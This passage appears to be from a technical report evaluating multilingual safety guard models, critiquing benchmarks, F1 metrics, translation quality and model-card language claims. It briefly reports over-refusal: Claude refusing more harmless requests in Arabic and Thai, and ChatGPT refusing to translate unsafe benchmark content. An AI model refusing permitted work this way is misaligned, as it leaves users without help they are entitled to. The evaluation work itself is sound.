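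Indonesian scores on RTP-LX raise a similar doubt. The largest Qwen3Guard scores 75.3 in Indonesian and PolyGuard scores 74.6, which are 10.9 and 10.3 points below their respective next-lowest named languages. Qwen3Guard's fine-tuning data contained more Indonesian than Arabic, while PolyGuard's contained none. Such similar drops despite such different training suggest that the cause is the Indonesian prompts or their labels rather than training. But the prompts can't be harder for every guard, because Llama Guard 3 scores slightly higher in Indonesian than in any other named language.

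### Southeast Asian languages

In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested guards in English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia: Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They collected 18,846 safe and 10,758 unsafe prompts in English, turned 1,799 of the unsafe ones into jailbreaks, and translated all the prompts into the other nine languages with Google Translate. They used 5% of the data to train their own guard, 5% for validation and the rest for testing, and kept all ten versions of each prompt in the same split.

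The first two columns of figures show recall on unsafe prompts without jailbreaks. Precision is measured on the whole test, and the false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Guard | Recall, English | Recall, nine other languages | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58.8% | 49.6% | 91% | about 3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7% | 29.4% | 96% | about 1% |
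| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 45% | 45% | 36% | about 46% |

OpenAI's guard matches the larger Llama Guard 3 in English but misses far more harmful prompts in other languages. The smaller Llama Guard 3 shows no gap between English and other languages, but it does no better than choosing prompts at random, since harmful prompts make up 36% of the test and 36% of what it flags. A result that poor may mean that something went wrong when the researchers ran it. Either way, the lack of a gap is only useful if the English score is good.

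Shan and colleagues also report that the larger Llama Guard 3's recall falls by 18 points on multilingual jailbreaks. That figure compares ordinary unsafe prompts in English with jailbreaks in all ten languages, so it combines the effect of jailbreaking with the effect of language. A buyer can't use it as a measure of the language gap.

SEALGuard, a version of the regional language model SeaLLM fine-tuned on this data, reached an F1 of 98, with 97.2% recall and 98.9% precision, and had the highest F1 in all ten languages. This is a good result for trained coverage, but the test was easier than it should have been. The safe prompts all came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the unsafe ones came from other datasets. A guard trained on the same mixture could therefore score well by recognising each dataset's style, without judging harm. A fairer test would draw safe and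 unsafe prompts from the same source.

Without fine-tuning, SeaLLM caught only 15% of the harmful prompts and had an F1 of 26, even though its developers built it for these languages. This supports the earlier point about premise 1 that a backbone can be proficient in a language without being able to moderate content in it.

### What an average can hide

A guard can have a good average across languages and still fail in one of them. Scores of 86.75 in 16 languages and 40 in a seventeenth average 84. Kumar and colleagues give only one F1 per guard for all 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, so PolyGuard's 87.1 on prompts could come from 17 similar scores or from 16 good ones and a failure.

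The larger Llama Guard 3's recall of 49.6% in Shan and colleagues' test is also an average over nine languages. Recall might be close to 50% in each language, or it might equally match the model's English recall of 58.8% in six and be only 31% in the other three. If those three were Khmer, Lao and Burmese, the average would overstate the recall an operator in Vientiane could expect in Lao.

The average also depends on which languages it includes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* treats its 30 "other" languages on RTP-LX as having limited training data, but they include German and Thai. German makes up 3.0% of Qwen3Guard's fine-tuning data, more than Spanish, which the table lists by name. The average of 83.9 therefore mixes trained coverage with transfer. Two languages out of 30 can't change it much (if both scored 90, the other 28 would average about 83.5), but a developer still can't present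 the whole figure as evidence about unseen languages.

Some averages combine different settings of the same guard. On seven sets of English prompts, the report gives the largest Qwen3Guard an average of 90.0, using whichever mode scored higher on each set. But an operator has to choose one mode for the traffic, and the average is 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, both slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0.

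The choice of mode matters much more outside English, as the Arabic scores showed earlier. An operator who finds strict mode too sensitive might switch to loose mode, which raises the English score on ToxicChat from 68.9 to 82.8. In the 30 other languages on RTP-LX, the same switch lowers the average score from 83.9 to 43.9. The report's best English and multilingual scores come from different configurations.

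### Sets with only harmful prompts

Precision is always 1 on a set with no harmless items, so with recall R, F1 becomes

F1 = 2 × 1 × R / (1 + R) = 2R / (1 + R)

F1 then depends on recall alone and understates misses. Recall of 90% gives an F1 of 94.7, 80% gives 88.9 and 50% gives 66.7, so a guard that misses one harmful prompt in five loses only about 11 points.

Solving the formula for recall gives R = F1 / (2 − F1), with F1 between 0 and 1. RTP-LX is close enough to an all-harmful set for a rough conversion. WildGuard, which scores 17.3 in Arabic, therefore catches about one toxic prompt in ten in that language, compared with roughly nine in ten in English. The smallest Qwen3Guard scores 90.2 in English and 75.7 in Arabic, which correspond to recall of about 82% and 61%, so a 14.5-point gap in F1 is a gap of about 21 points in recall.

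A guard that flags everything has perfect recall and scores 100 on such a set. More generally, if a share p of the items is harmful, flagging everything gives precision p and recall 1, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Any guard should be compared with this figure before anyone calls its score good.

| Set | Harmful share | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 100% | 100 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 50% | 66.7 |
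| XSTest | 44% | 61.5 |
| PolyGuardPrompts (prompts) | about 43% | about 60 |
| Shan and colleagues' test | 36% | 53.4 |

A guard can flag nearly everything in practice. Shan and colleagues also combined a 1.5-billion-parameter SeaLLM model with NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit that needs no fine-tuning. This system caught 89.5% of the harmful prompts with a precision of 34.9%, so it also flagged about 96% of the safe ones. Its F1 was 50.2, below the score for flagging everything. With the same recall on a set of only harmful prompts, its F1 would have been 94.4.

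That is slightly higher than CREST's result on MultiJail. Bansal and Mishra report an F1 of 93.4 for the smaller version of CREST and 93.3 for the larger one, with all the set's languages pooled. If they labeled every prompt as harmful, both versions caught about 87% of them. MultiJail has the same 315 prompts in each of ten languages, so a guard that caught 97% of prompts in nine languages and none in the tenth would get about the same pooled score.

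On XSTest, the two versions of CREST scored only 67.0 and 69.8. A guard that flagged every prompt would score 61.5 on the standard mix of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. Bansal and Mishra don't state the mix in their multilingual version of XSTest, but if it was the standard one, CREST beat that guard by 5.5 and 8.3 points.

An F1 of 69.8 on that mix still leaves the error rates wide open. Each row below would produce it.

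| Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 87% | 50% |
| 100% | 69% |

If CREST's recall on XSTest was about the same as on MultiJail, the third row applies, and the larger version flagged about half of the safe prompts. Its false-positive rate on everyday messages would probably be much lower, because the safe prompts in XSTest are meant to provoke false alarms. But its recall on XSTest may have been lower than on MultiJail, and without recall and false-positive rates for each language, a buyer can't tell whether CREST errs by missing harm or by blocking harmless questions.

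Wang and Li report that OpenGuardrails scores 90.5 on RTP-LX in English, 99.0 in Arabic and 98.6 on average in the 30 other languages. Nearly all the prompts are toxic, so a guard could produce this pattern just by flagging more text outside English. Over-flagging can't explain all of OpenGuardrails' results, because the guard also averages 97.2 on PolyGuard's multilingual responses, some of which are harmless. Measuring how much of its lead in Arabic comes from better detection would require testing it on harmless Arabic prompts as well.

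## Translated tests compared with text written by native speakers

Premise 4 requires that tests resemble what speakers of the language write, since a test with plenty of harmless prompts can still mislead if its messages are unlike the ones people send. This requirement is hard for most published tests to meet because much of their material was first written in English. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them for safety. Only seven of the 27 got the top mark for using text that originated in the language under test. MultiJail got the middle mark, which is meant for a mix of native and translated text, although all its non-English prompts are translations. The marks are rough because two raters agreed only weakly on this question (0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement).

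The scores of CREST, Bansal and Mishra's guard, suggest that the difference between the two kinds of test may be large. The larger version averaged in the mid-80s on translated sets but scored 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of culturally specific questions. That drop of nearly 30 points can't all be due to translation, because the questions also cover different subjects and probably use a different idea of harm. A guard could lose points on them even in its best language.

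### Mistranslated prompts

A translated test normally keeps the labels from the English original. If the translation changes the meaning of a prompt, the label may no longer fit. MultiJail includes a question about drugging someone's drink, but in both the Chinese and the Bengali versions the question is about drinking someone else's drink. A guard that classified the translated question as safe would be correct, but its answer would count as a miss.

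*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports this error in MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Native speakers rated 945 translations, judging 40 poor or unintelligible and finding notable problems in another 66, so about 11% were flawed. Even if all 40 had become harmless, a perfect guard would still score 96% recall. Errors on this scale can't explain the gaps of 20 points or more that some guards show.

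Translators can also remove harmful material from a test. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content for the SafetyBench benchmark and altered some unsafe answers, so the developers switched to another translator. If a developer drops the refused prompts, the test loses some of its most harmful items in every language except English.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far translation quality explains differences in safety between languages. They studied chat models rather than guards, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of each question. Here the chat model takes the place of the student, and a safe answer counts as correct:

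P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns a number into a probability, as in DuoGuard. The term θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the extra difficulty of the language as a whole is γ, and the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language is τ. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

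A bad translation should produce a high τ. The researchers estimated these quantities from 1.9 million answers to MultiJail prompts in ten languages. They found a correlation of about −0.10 between τ and four automatic measures of translation quality. Squaring that gives 0.01, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ.

A poor translation can still have a large effect on an individual prompt. Translations that native speakers rated as poor had an average τ of 0.582, compared with 0.125 for good ones. With δ, β and γ set to zero, a model of average safety (θ = 0.92) has a 90% chance of answering a prompt with the average α of 2.72 safely if the translation is good, and a 71% chance if it is poor. Poor translations explain little overall because MultiJail has few of them.

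For the same reason, the 1% figure doesn't apply to raw machine translation. People translated MultiJail, so the translation quality varies little and can't explain much. If every Swahili prompt sounded slightly foreign, that would also count towards γ, the difficulty of Swahili as a whole, and leave τ unchanged. The study included no prompts originally written in Swahili, so it couldn't compare translations with original Swahili text.

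The study also found that English is not always the safest language. Of the 61 model configurations, 22 gave their highest share of unsafe answers in English, including all 16 configurations of Grok. Many of the 61 are the same model at different settings, and the pattern held for six of the 16 underlying models. Prompts written in English might work best in English, but Zhang and colleagues doubt this explanation because other model families showed the opposite pattern on the same prompts. For guards, too, a translated prompt may be easier or harder than its original, and the direction can't be assumed.

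### Wording, dialects and local harms

An accurate translation can still be unlike anything a native speaker would write. It tends to keep the English original's order of ideas and level of formality. This probably helps a guard trained mainly on English or translated examples, since the prompt closely resembles its training data.

The best evidence for this again comes from chat models. Mustafa and Wu summarise IndoSafety, a benchmark whose developers compared formal Indonesian with colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian, which is what translation engines mostly produce, gave unsafe answers much more often in the other varieties.

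Of the 27 safety benchmarks in the review, 18 don't account for dialects or messages that mix languages. This affects how well they measure false alarms as well as missed harm. Mustafa and Wu cite tests of simple filters that block any text to which a language model assigns a low probability. These filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language ones. A fine-tuned guard should do much better, but a test in standard Bengali can't show that it does so on the mixed Bengali and English that many people type.

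Some harms have no English original. A translator working from English prompts has no reason to produce *inyenzi* as a slur. IndoSafety has seven categories of harm specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. None of them appears in the lists of harms that most guards use. NVIDIA tried to fix this in CultureGuard by adapting prompts before translating them, but Mustafa and Wu argue that the adaptation mostly replaced names. A prompt about a US Social Security number becomes one about Aadhaar, India's identity number, but the kind of harm stays the same.

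Whether a guard should catch these local harms depends on the operator's policy. An Indonesian bank may not want its chatbot's guard to flag discussions of separatism. But if an operator does want local harms caught, a translated test provides no evidence that the guard can catch them.

### One translation engine for training and testing

MultiJail's Bengali version translates "drugs" with a word that means medicine in a question about selling drugs to children. If a translation engine always made the same mistake, a guard fine-tuned on its output could learn to associate the word for medicine with drug dealing. A test from the same engine would contain the same mistake, so the guard would score well. In use, it might flag a pharmacist's question and miss a message containing the word that dealers use.

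This problem could affect Nemotron 3.5. According to NVIDIA's model card, all the human-written prompts in the training data were in English, and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. The table shows how the card's multilingual test sets were made and the model's F1 scores on prompts, out of 100.

| Test set | Source of the text outside English | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XSafety | Google Translate, corrected by proofreaders | 72 |
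| LinguaSafe | partly Google Translate, revised by a language model and checked by people | 71 |
| Multilingual Aegis, cultural and generic | probably Google Translate | 82 |
| Multilingual Aegis, cultural and adapted | probably Google Translate | 97 |
| PolyGuardPrompts | GPT-4o | 80 |
| RTP-LX | mostly professional translators | 89 |
| MultiJail | native speakers, translating | 95 |
| Aya Red-teaming | native speakers, writing their own prompts | 97 |

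The entries for Multilingual Aegis are inferred. NVIDIA lists the CultureGuard dataset as a source of both training and test data, and the names of the two sets match the kinds of prompt in it. Google Translate produced the text in that dataset's other languages. If the inference is right, four of the eight sets were translated with the same engine as the training data, and two of those also share its source prompts and method of adaptation.

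The scores show no clear benefit from the shared engine. Two of the sets that began as Google Translate output have the lowest scores in the table, and the guard did as well on Aya Red-teaming, which native speakers wrote, as on any other set. That is evidence against the idea that a guard trained on machine translation must fail on native writing. But all the prompts in Aya Red-teaming are meant to be harmful, so an F1 of 97 means only that the guard caught about 94% of them. The sets also differ too much in subject and labelling to isolate the engine's effect. To measure it, NVIDIA would have to translate one set of prompts with both Google Translate and another engine, then compare the guard's scores on the two versions.

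### UbuntuGuard: African scenarios in ten languages

Several recent tests start from local material, though most of them still use translation at some stage. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, began with questions that 155 professionals in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers from chatbots. The writers included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. The researchers turned a selection of the English questions into a test in four steps:

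1. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question on how a chatbot should behave in that country and subject.
2. Two other language models wrote a pair of conversations for each question, one that followed the rules and one that broke them.
3. Google Translate translated the rules and conversations into African languages.
4. A language model scored the translations, and the researchers discarded any pair in which the rules or the conversation scored 70% or less. Four native speakers had helped to set this limit by checking 20 examples each in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo.

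The test therefore describes local harms in wording that isn't local. The filter also removed about three quarters of the Igbo examples and all of those in Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, leaving the material that Google Translate handles best.

The table shows F1 for eight guards. The last three take rules as input with each conversation, while the others apply a fixed definition of harm.

| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
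|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard, 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard, 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard, 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

About half the conversations break the rules, so flagging every one would score about 67. CultureGuard does no better than that when everything is in an African language. It scores 86.8 on the same scenarios in English, so the main problem must be the languages or Google's translations into them, rather than the local subject matter.

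CultureGuard's errors were mostly false alarms. Abdullahi and colleagues report that it missed its largest share of violations in English. Its F1 was lower in African languages even though it missed fewer violations there, so it must have wrongly flagged many more conversations that followed the rules. If half the conversations broke the rules, the published scores imply that it flagged at least half of those that didn't. On translated prompts in nine Indian languages, the same guard had scored less than five points below its English result, so success in one group of unseen languages is evidently a poor predictor of success in another.

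Error rates also varied among the African languages. With everything translated, the models chosen for this comparison misjudged 24% of the Swahili conversations and 44% of those in Nyanja, a major language of Malawi. Guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time. The models misjudged 41% of the conversations in Ewe, spoken in Ghana, when the rules stayed in English. The automatic check rated the Ewe translations highly, but no Ewe speaker confirmed this, so nobody knows how many of the errors came from the translations.

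Translating the rules could matter as much as translating the conversation. It lowered the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score by almost 30 points but raised DynaGuard's by nearly eight. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani at Mozilla.ai found a similar inconsistency. They wrote 30 questions for asylum seekers and caseworkers in English, with human-checked Farsi translations, and had three chatbots answer them. Three guards then judged each answer against the same policy in English and in Farsi. Changing only the policy's language moved the scores of one guard, Glider, by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases. For another, FlowJudge, this happened in at most 3.3% of cases, but FlowJudge gave nearly every answer a high score.

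The asylum questions also show that harm can depend on the user's situation. Advising someone to contact their country's embassy is harmless in most conversations, but it could expose a political refugee to arrest. A general-purpose guard would be unlikely to flag it.

### SalamahBench: Arabic and its dialects

Most Arabic tests are written in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, while people usually speak and often type in a regional one. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) collected 8,270 harmful prompts and produced each in the standard variety and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic.

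Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model, wrote the dialect versions. Some source prompts were originally in dialect, but the researchers converted them to standard Arabic before Gemini translated them into all five dialects, so the original wording was lost. Native speakers checked 120 Egyptian prompts and scored them 4.99 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but 4.59 for sounding truly Egyptian. The other four dialects had no such check.

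The main experiment tested chat models. Averaged over eleven kinds of harm, the share of unsafe answers from Karnak, an Arabic model, rose from 21.5% in standard Arabic to 25.4% in the dialects. ALLaM, another Arabic model, showed no reliable change. For Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model, the share rose from 1.3% to between 3.4% and 5.9%, depending on the dialect.

Qwen3Guard labelled the answers behind these figures, so the researchers also compared three guards' labels with human judgements of 1,440 answers. The false-positive rates below follow from the published accuracy and recall.

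| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict mode | 89.0% | about 18% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 23.4% | about 4% |
| PolyGuard | 6.7% | about 3% |

PolyGuard's result is striking because its developers trained it in Arabic and it scored 84.9 on the Arabic part of RTP-LX. RTP-LX contains toxic prompts, many with coarse language, while this test contains chatbots' answers to harmful requests. Training in Arabic and a good score on one kind of Arabic text evidently don't guarantee that a guard can handle another kind.

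The comparison favours Qwen3Guard, however. The researchers chose about half the answers because at least one of the guards had flagged them. Qwen3Guard flags far more than the other two, so many of those answers were in the sample only because it had flagged them. This raises its measured recall and lowers that of the others. The test also barely covers dialects, because 98.5% of the answers were in standard Arabic, whatever the dialect of the prompt. A guard that screens users' messages in Moroccan Arabic would still need a separate test.

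### RabakBench and LinguaSafe

RabakBench comes from Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It treats Singlish, the local English-based creole, as a separate variety and combines local material with translated or synthetic text. According to Mustafa and Wu, its developers tested 13 guards and found very large differences between languages.

| Guard | Higher F1 | Lower F1 |
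|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.89 (Singlish) | 2.32 (Tamil) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.50 (Singlish) | 0.06 (Chinese) |

WildGuard did best on Singlish, which translated tests leave out. It was trained on English data, and Singlish shares much of its vocabulary with English, while Tamil uses a different script and has almost no words in common with English. For a guard trained on English, a language's distance from English matters more than whether the test uses local text. The Amazon guard scored 0.06, which is so low that the guard probably wasn't processing Chinese at all in the tested configuration.

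LinguaSafe is broader, with about 45,000 prompts in 12 languages. Some are native text, and others are translations that a language model and human reviewers revised. Mustafa and Wu report that the revision reduced the translation error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. Raw machine translation can therefore be far worse than the human translations in MultiJail, though the two studies may not count errors the same way.

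LinguaSafe also measures how often models refuse harmless requests. Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it also refused more harmless requests in those languages, which a test with only harmful prompts would have missed.

LinguaSafe can't yet isolate the effect of native writing. Zhang and colleagues point out that native speakers wrote only a fraction of its prompts, and that these prompts have no matching versions in other languages. Abdelnasser and colleagues note that LinguaSafe doesn't report how much of its Arabic text is native. A single Arabic score therefore mixes native and translated text in unknown proportions.

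### The case for translated tests

A translated test has the same items and labels in every language, so if a guard scores 90 in English and 50 in Thai, the language or the translation almost certainly caused the drop. We can't draw that conclusion from data collected separately in each language. Mustafa and Wu cite a hate speech competition where the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India with little digitised text, and 0.81 in English. The Bodo annotators agreed with one another much more often than the English annotators did (0.633 against 0.366), so the Bodo score may be higher because the labels were clearer.

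Native data also takes a lot of work to collect, and it has gaps. The AfriHate project needed more than 20 institutions to collect hate speech in 15 African languages, and some of those languages still had fewer than 200 hateful examples. For AraSafe, 110 Arabic speakers wrote about 12,000 prompts, of which only 1,254 were harmful, and about two thirds of the writers came from Egypt. A developer who wants a first result in 50 languages will almost certainly have to translate tests.

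Local wording does not always change the outcome. Oppong and colleagues got similar measurements inside chat models when native speakers adapted the prompts to local usage. Nemotron 3.5 caught most of the prompts that native speakers wrote for Aya Red-teaming.

A good translated test, with its translations checked by people, can measure the language gap on familiar kinds of harm, compare two guards or two versions of one guard, and show that a guard fails in a language. A failure is the most informative result, because a guard that misses a plainly worded threat in Tamil is unlikely to catch a veiled one. A pass is weaker evidence, because the guard may still miss local slurs or flag ordinary messages in a dialect, so a translated test can't establish its error rates on real traffic.

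The native prompts in Aya Red-teaming come with English translations, so they could combine the advantages of both kinds of test. A developer could run a guard on both versions, measure the language gap on text originally written in Hindi or Serbian, and check whether the gap is larger for harms the writers marked as local.

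## What model cards for guard models claim about languages

Few operators will test a guard on native text before choosing it. Most will start with the languages listed on its model card, but a developer can list a language without testing the guard in it. Developers usually write that a guard "supports" a language, which could refer to any of the four kinds of coverage.

The table compares the language claims for five guard models. Only Shieldstral is new. The French company Mistral released this three-billion-parameter model in August 2026 with a card titled *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*. Developers revise their pages, so each row gives the date of the version it describes.

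| Guard | Page | Languages claimed | Languages in the fine-tuning data | Languages scored separately on that page | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard, 0.5B | model card, March 2025 | 29, credited to Qwen2.5 | mainly 4 | none | "retaining the broader language coverage" |
| DuoGuard, 1.5B | model card, March 2025 | 29, credited to two different backbones | mainly 4 | none | the same |
| PolyGuard | paper, April 2025 | 17 | 17 | none on its 17-language test | a tool "for 17 Languages" |
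| CREST | paper, December 2025 | 100 | 13 | 17 | "supports 100 languages" |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Hugging Face card, July 2026 | 12 | not stated | none | "Supported languages include" |
| Nemotron 3.5 | API documentation, July 2026 | 9 | not stated | none | the same |
| Shieldstral | model card, August 2026 | 12 | not stated | none | a list headed "Multilingual" |

CREST's developers claim the most languages, 100, but trained it on only 13, while Kumar and colleagues claim 17 for PolyGuard and fine-tuned it on all of them. NVIDIA and Mistral don't state which languages their fine-tuning data contained, so a buyer can't separate trained coverage from inherited coverage. NVIDIA's list may also be incomplete, since it is introduced with "supported languages include". None of these lists amounts to verified coverage, because only CREST comes with scores for individual languages, and these are F1 scores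 without false-positive rates.

### DuoGuard's 29 languages

DuoGuard's developers write on its model card that Qwen2.5 supports 29 languages, but they don't say that DuoGuard supports them all. Both this card and Qwen's list only 13 of the languages, so readers can't tell from either whether Polish, for example, is one of the other 16.

The word "retaining" in DuoGuard's model card implies that fine-tuning did not harm the model's performance in languages such as Thai. Only a test of the guard could show this, and the card reports no scores in any language. NVIDIA's English-only guard gives a reason for doubt, since it did worse than its own backbone on non-English prompts.

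The card for the 1.5-billion-parameter DuoGuard is inconsistent about which model it describes. Its text uses the name of a sibling, DuoGuard-1B-Llama-3.2-transfer, and gives the backbone as Llama-3.2-1B, "supporting 29 languages". Two sentences later, it attributes the guard's language coverage to Qwen2.5, but a guard built on Meta's Llama can't inherit its languages from Alibaba's Qwen. The card's metadata and sample code both point to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Most likely, someone adapted the original card for the Llama version by changing the backbone's name but not its languages, then pasted that text into the card for the larger Qwen version.

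If so, the 1.5-billion-parameter guard has a Qwen2.5 backbone, and the inherited claim is as good as it was for the smaller guard. But the same claim of 29 languages passed from a Qwen model to a Llama model and back without anyone correcting it, which can easily happen when the number doesn't depend on any test of the guard.

Other people repeated the claim with varying care. Mozilla.ai maintains a software library that runs many guards through a common interface. In August 2026, its documentation page *DuoGuard* listed the four fine-tuning languages and added "broader coverage inherited from the Qwen 2.5 / Llama 3.2 base models". Mozilla.ai left out the number and kept the word "inherited", so the sentence is still accurate about where the coverage comes from, but it extends the claim to Llama. The page also gives Mozilla.ai's own results on ten datasets, including false-positive rates,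 which the developers' card lacks. DuoGuard flagged 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 24.2% of those in OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The page doesn't break down any of the results by language.

Bansal and Mishra's overview of guards drops the distinction between languages in the fine-tuning data and languages in the backbone. Its "Language Count" column, which the caption explains as the number of supported languages, gives 29 for DuoGuard, 17 for PolyGuard and 8 for Llama Guard 3. The DuoGuard figure counts backbone languages and the PolyGuard figure counts fine-tuning languages, so they don't show that DuoGuard covers more. DuoGuard's fine-tuning data has only 4 languages. PolyGuard's smallest version also comes from a Qwen model, so a count of its backbone languages would be about as high as DuoGuard's.

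The count also influenced which languages Bansal and Mishra tested. They compared guards in five "commonly supported" European languages, and Italian and Portuguese qualified only because of DuoGuard's inherited claim to support them. DuoGuard did about ten points worse in those two than in the languages it was trained on.

The same paper also reports a poor result for DuoGuard outside its training languages. On a set of harmful prompts that mix several languages, DuoGuard scored an F1 of 53.1, which corresponds to a recall of about 36%. The smallest PolyGuard, about the same size, had a recall of about 75%.

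### CREST's 100 languages

Bansal and Mishra also make an inherited claim for their own guard, CREST. They write in the abstract that it supports 100 languages, and in their list of contributions that it supports "over 100". The number comes from XLM-R, CREST's backbone. In the appendix, they sort the supported languages into clusters and name 92, close to the 93 distinct languages on XLM-R's list.

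Of these 92 languages, 13 were in the fine-tuning data. Another 14 were not, but have separate published scores: French, Italian, Portuguese and the 11 languages that Bansal and Mishra chose for their transfer test. The remaining 65 were not in the fine-tuning data and have no separate published scores.

The claim for those 65 is still better founded than DuoGuard's. Bansal and Mishra designed the training to transfer, picked test languages from across the clusters, and found that the larger version of CREST scored between 82.6 and 86.3 in all 14 unseen languages. One can reasonably expect similar scores on similar translated tests in Catalan or Slovak, for example. The extrapolation is much weaker for Oromo, Xhosa and Scottish Gaelic, which also have no scores and had very little pretraining text.

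Most of those scores also come from a guard that the public couldn't download. When the paper came out, Bansal and Mishra had released only the smaller version of CREST, which scored 77.7 in Thai and 78.5 in Icelandic. The larger version scored 84.7 and 82.6. They claim that both versions cover the same 100 languages.

CREST's developers also used language support as a reason not to test competitors. They ran only CREST on MultiJail, RTP-LX and other multilingual sets because, they said, no other guard in the study supported every language in them. They left the other guards out of the 11-language test for a similar reason, although Thai was one of the 11 and both PolyGuard and DuoGuard claim to support it. Such comparisons select guards by the languages they claim to support, whether or not their developers have tested them in those languages. Testing every guard in every language would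 have shown whether CREST's long list of languages gave it any advantage over guards with shorter lists.

### The lists for Nemotron 3.5

NVIDIA publishes two language lists for Nemotron 3.5. The Hugging Face card for version 1.2 lists twelve languages, while the API documentation, which describes version 1.1, lists nine. Codersera, a blog for software developers, gives a third list, also with twelve languages.

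| Language | Hugging Face card | API documentation | Codersera |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish | yes | yes | yes |
| Thai | yes | yes | no |
| Italian, Korean | yes | no | yes |
| Dutch | yes | no | no |
| Portuguese, Russian | no | no | yes |

NVIDIA's two lists may reflect a real difference between versions. The nine languages are those of the CultureGuard dataset, which NVIDIA used for training. The list of twelve adds Dutch, Italian and Korean, which Joshi and colleagues added in the last step of their transfer experiment. NVIDIA may have trained version 1.2 on all twelve, though its card doesn't confirm this.

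It's also possible that nobody updated the text. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview*, the page for an older guard, lists the same nine languages in the same order. The API documentation for Nemotron 3.5 looks unfinished. A download command has a placeholder instead of the version, and the sample code loads a model with a different name. NVIDIA's catalogue page still listed the nine languages in mid-November 2026, more than five months after the release.

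The published scores don't show which explanation is right. On PolyGuardPrompts, both versions have an average F1 of 0.80 on prompts. If new training data had raised the Dutch, Italian and Korean scores by five points each, the average over 17 languages would have risen by less than one point, which rounding could hide. A Korean score for each version would be far more informative.

The guard's Hugging Face page lists Korean as a supported language, but its page in NVIDIA's catalogue doesn't, so a buyer in Seoul could reach a different conclusion depending on which page they read. Both lists could be accurate if the catalogue page correctly describes an older hosted version, but the buyer would have to notice the version numbers to work that out.

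Other companies have mixed the lists together. Vultr, a cloud provider that offers the guard, advertises support for 12 languages "out of the box", "including" the nine in the API documentation. The word "including" means the sentence isn't strictly wrong, but it doesn't name the other three. Codersera lists its own twelve languages as "explicit training coverage". Its list includes Portuguese and Russian, which are on neither of NVIDIA's lists, and omits Thai, which is on both.

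Codersera also claims that the guard inherits "strong zero-shot generalization across roughly 140 languages" from Gemma 3. According to the blog, this makes it "deployable globally", including for users who speak Southeast Asian, Scandinavian or less-resourced African languages.

Google claimed only "pretrained support" for most of Gemma 3's 140 languages. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B*, a post about the guard's predecessor, drops that qualification but still attributes the "support for over 140 languages" to Gemma 3. Codersera attributes the languages to the guard itself and uses them to recommend deploying it in places where nobody has tested it.

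NVIDIA's use of "global" may encourage this reading. Its launch post is titled "Customizable Multimodal Safety for Global Enterprise AI", and the Hugging Face card has the entry "Deployment Geography: Global". That entry appears with the licence terms, so it presumably means that customers may use the guard anywhere in the world, not that the guard works in every language spoken there.

### Shieldstral's shorter list and its warning

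In its card for Shieldstral, Mistral lists twelve languages, makes no claims about any others, and reports multilingual results as one pooled F1 per test. Under limitations, Mistral warns that reliability "varies across languages and domains represented unevenly in the training data." The card doesn't identify the weaker languages, so an operator would have to test all twelve to act on the warning.

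Mistral's technical report *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) states that the guard underperforms on prompts in Arabic, Indonesian and other low-resource languages. It gives F1 scores for ten guards on PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX combined, in ten named languages and a group called "Others". The table shows some of the results for prompts.

| Guard | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Others |
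|---|---|---|---|---|
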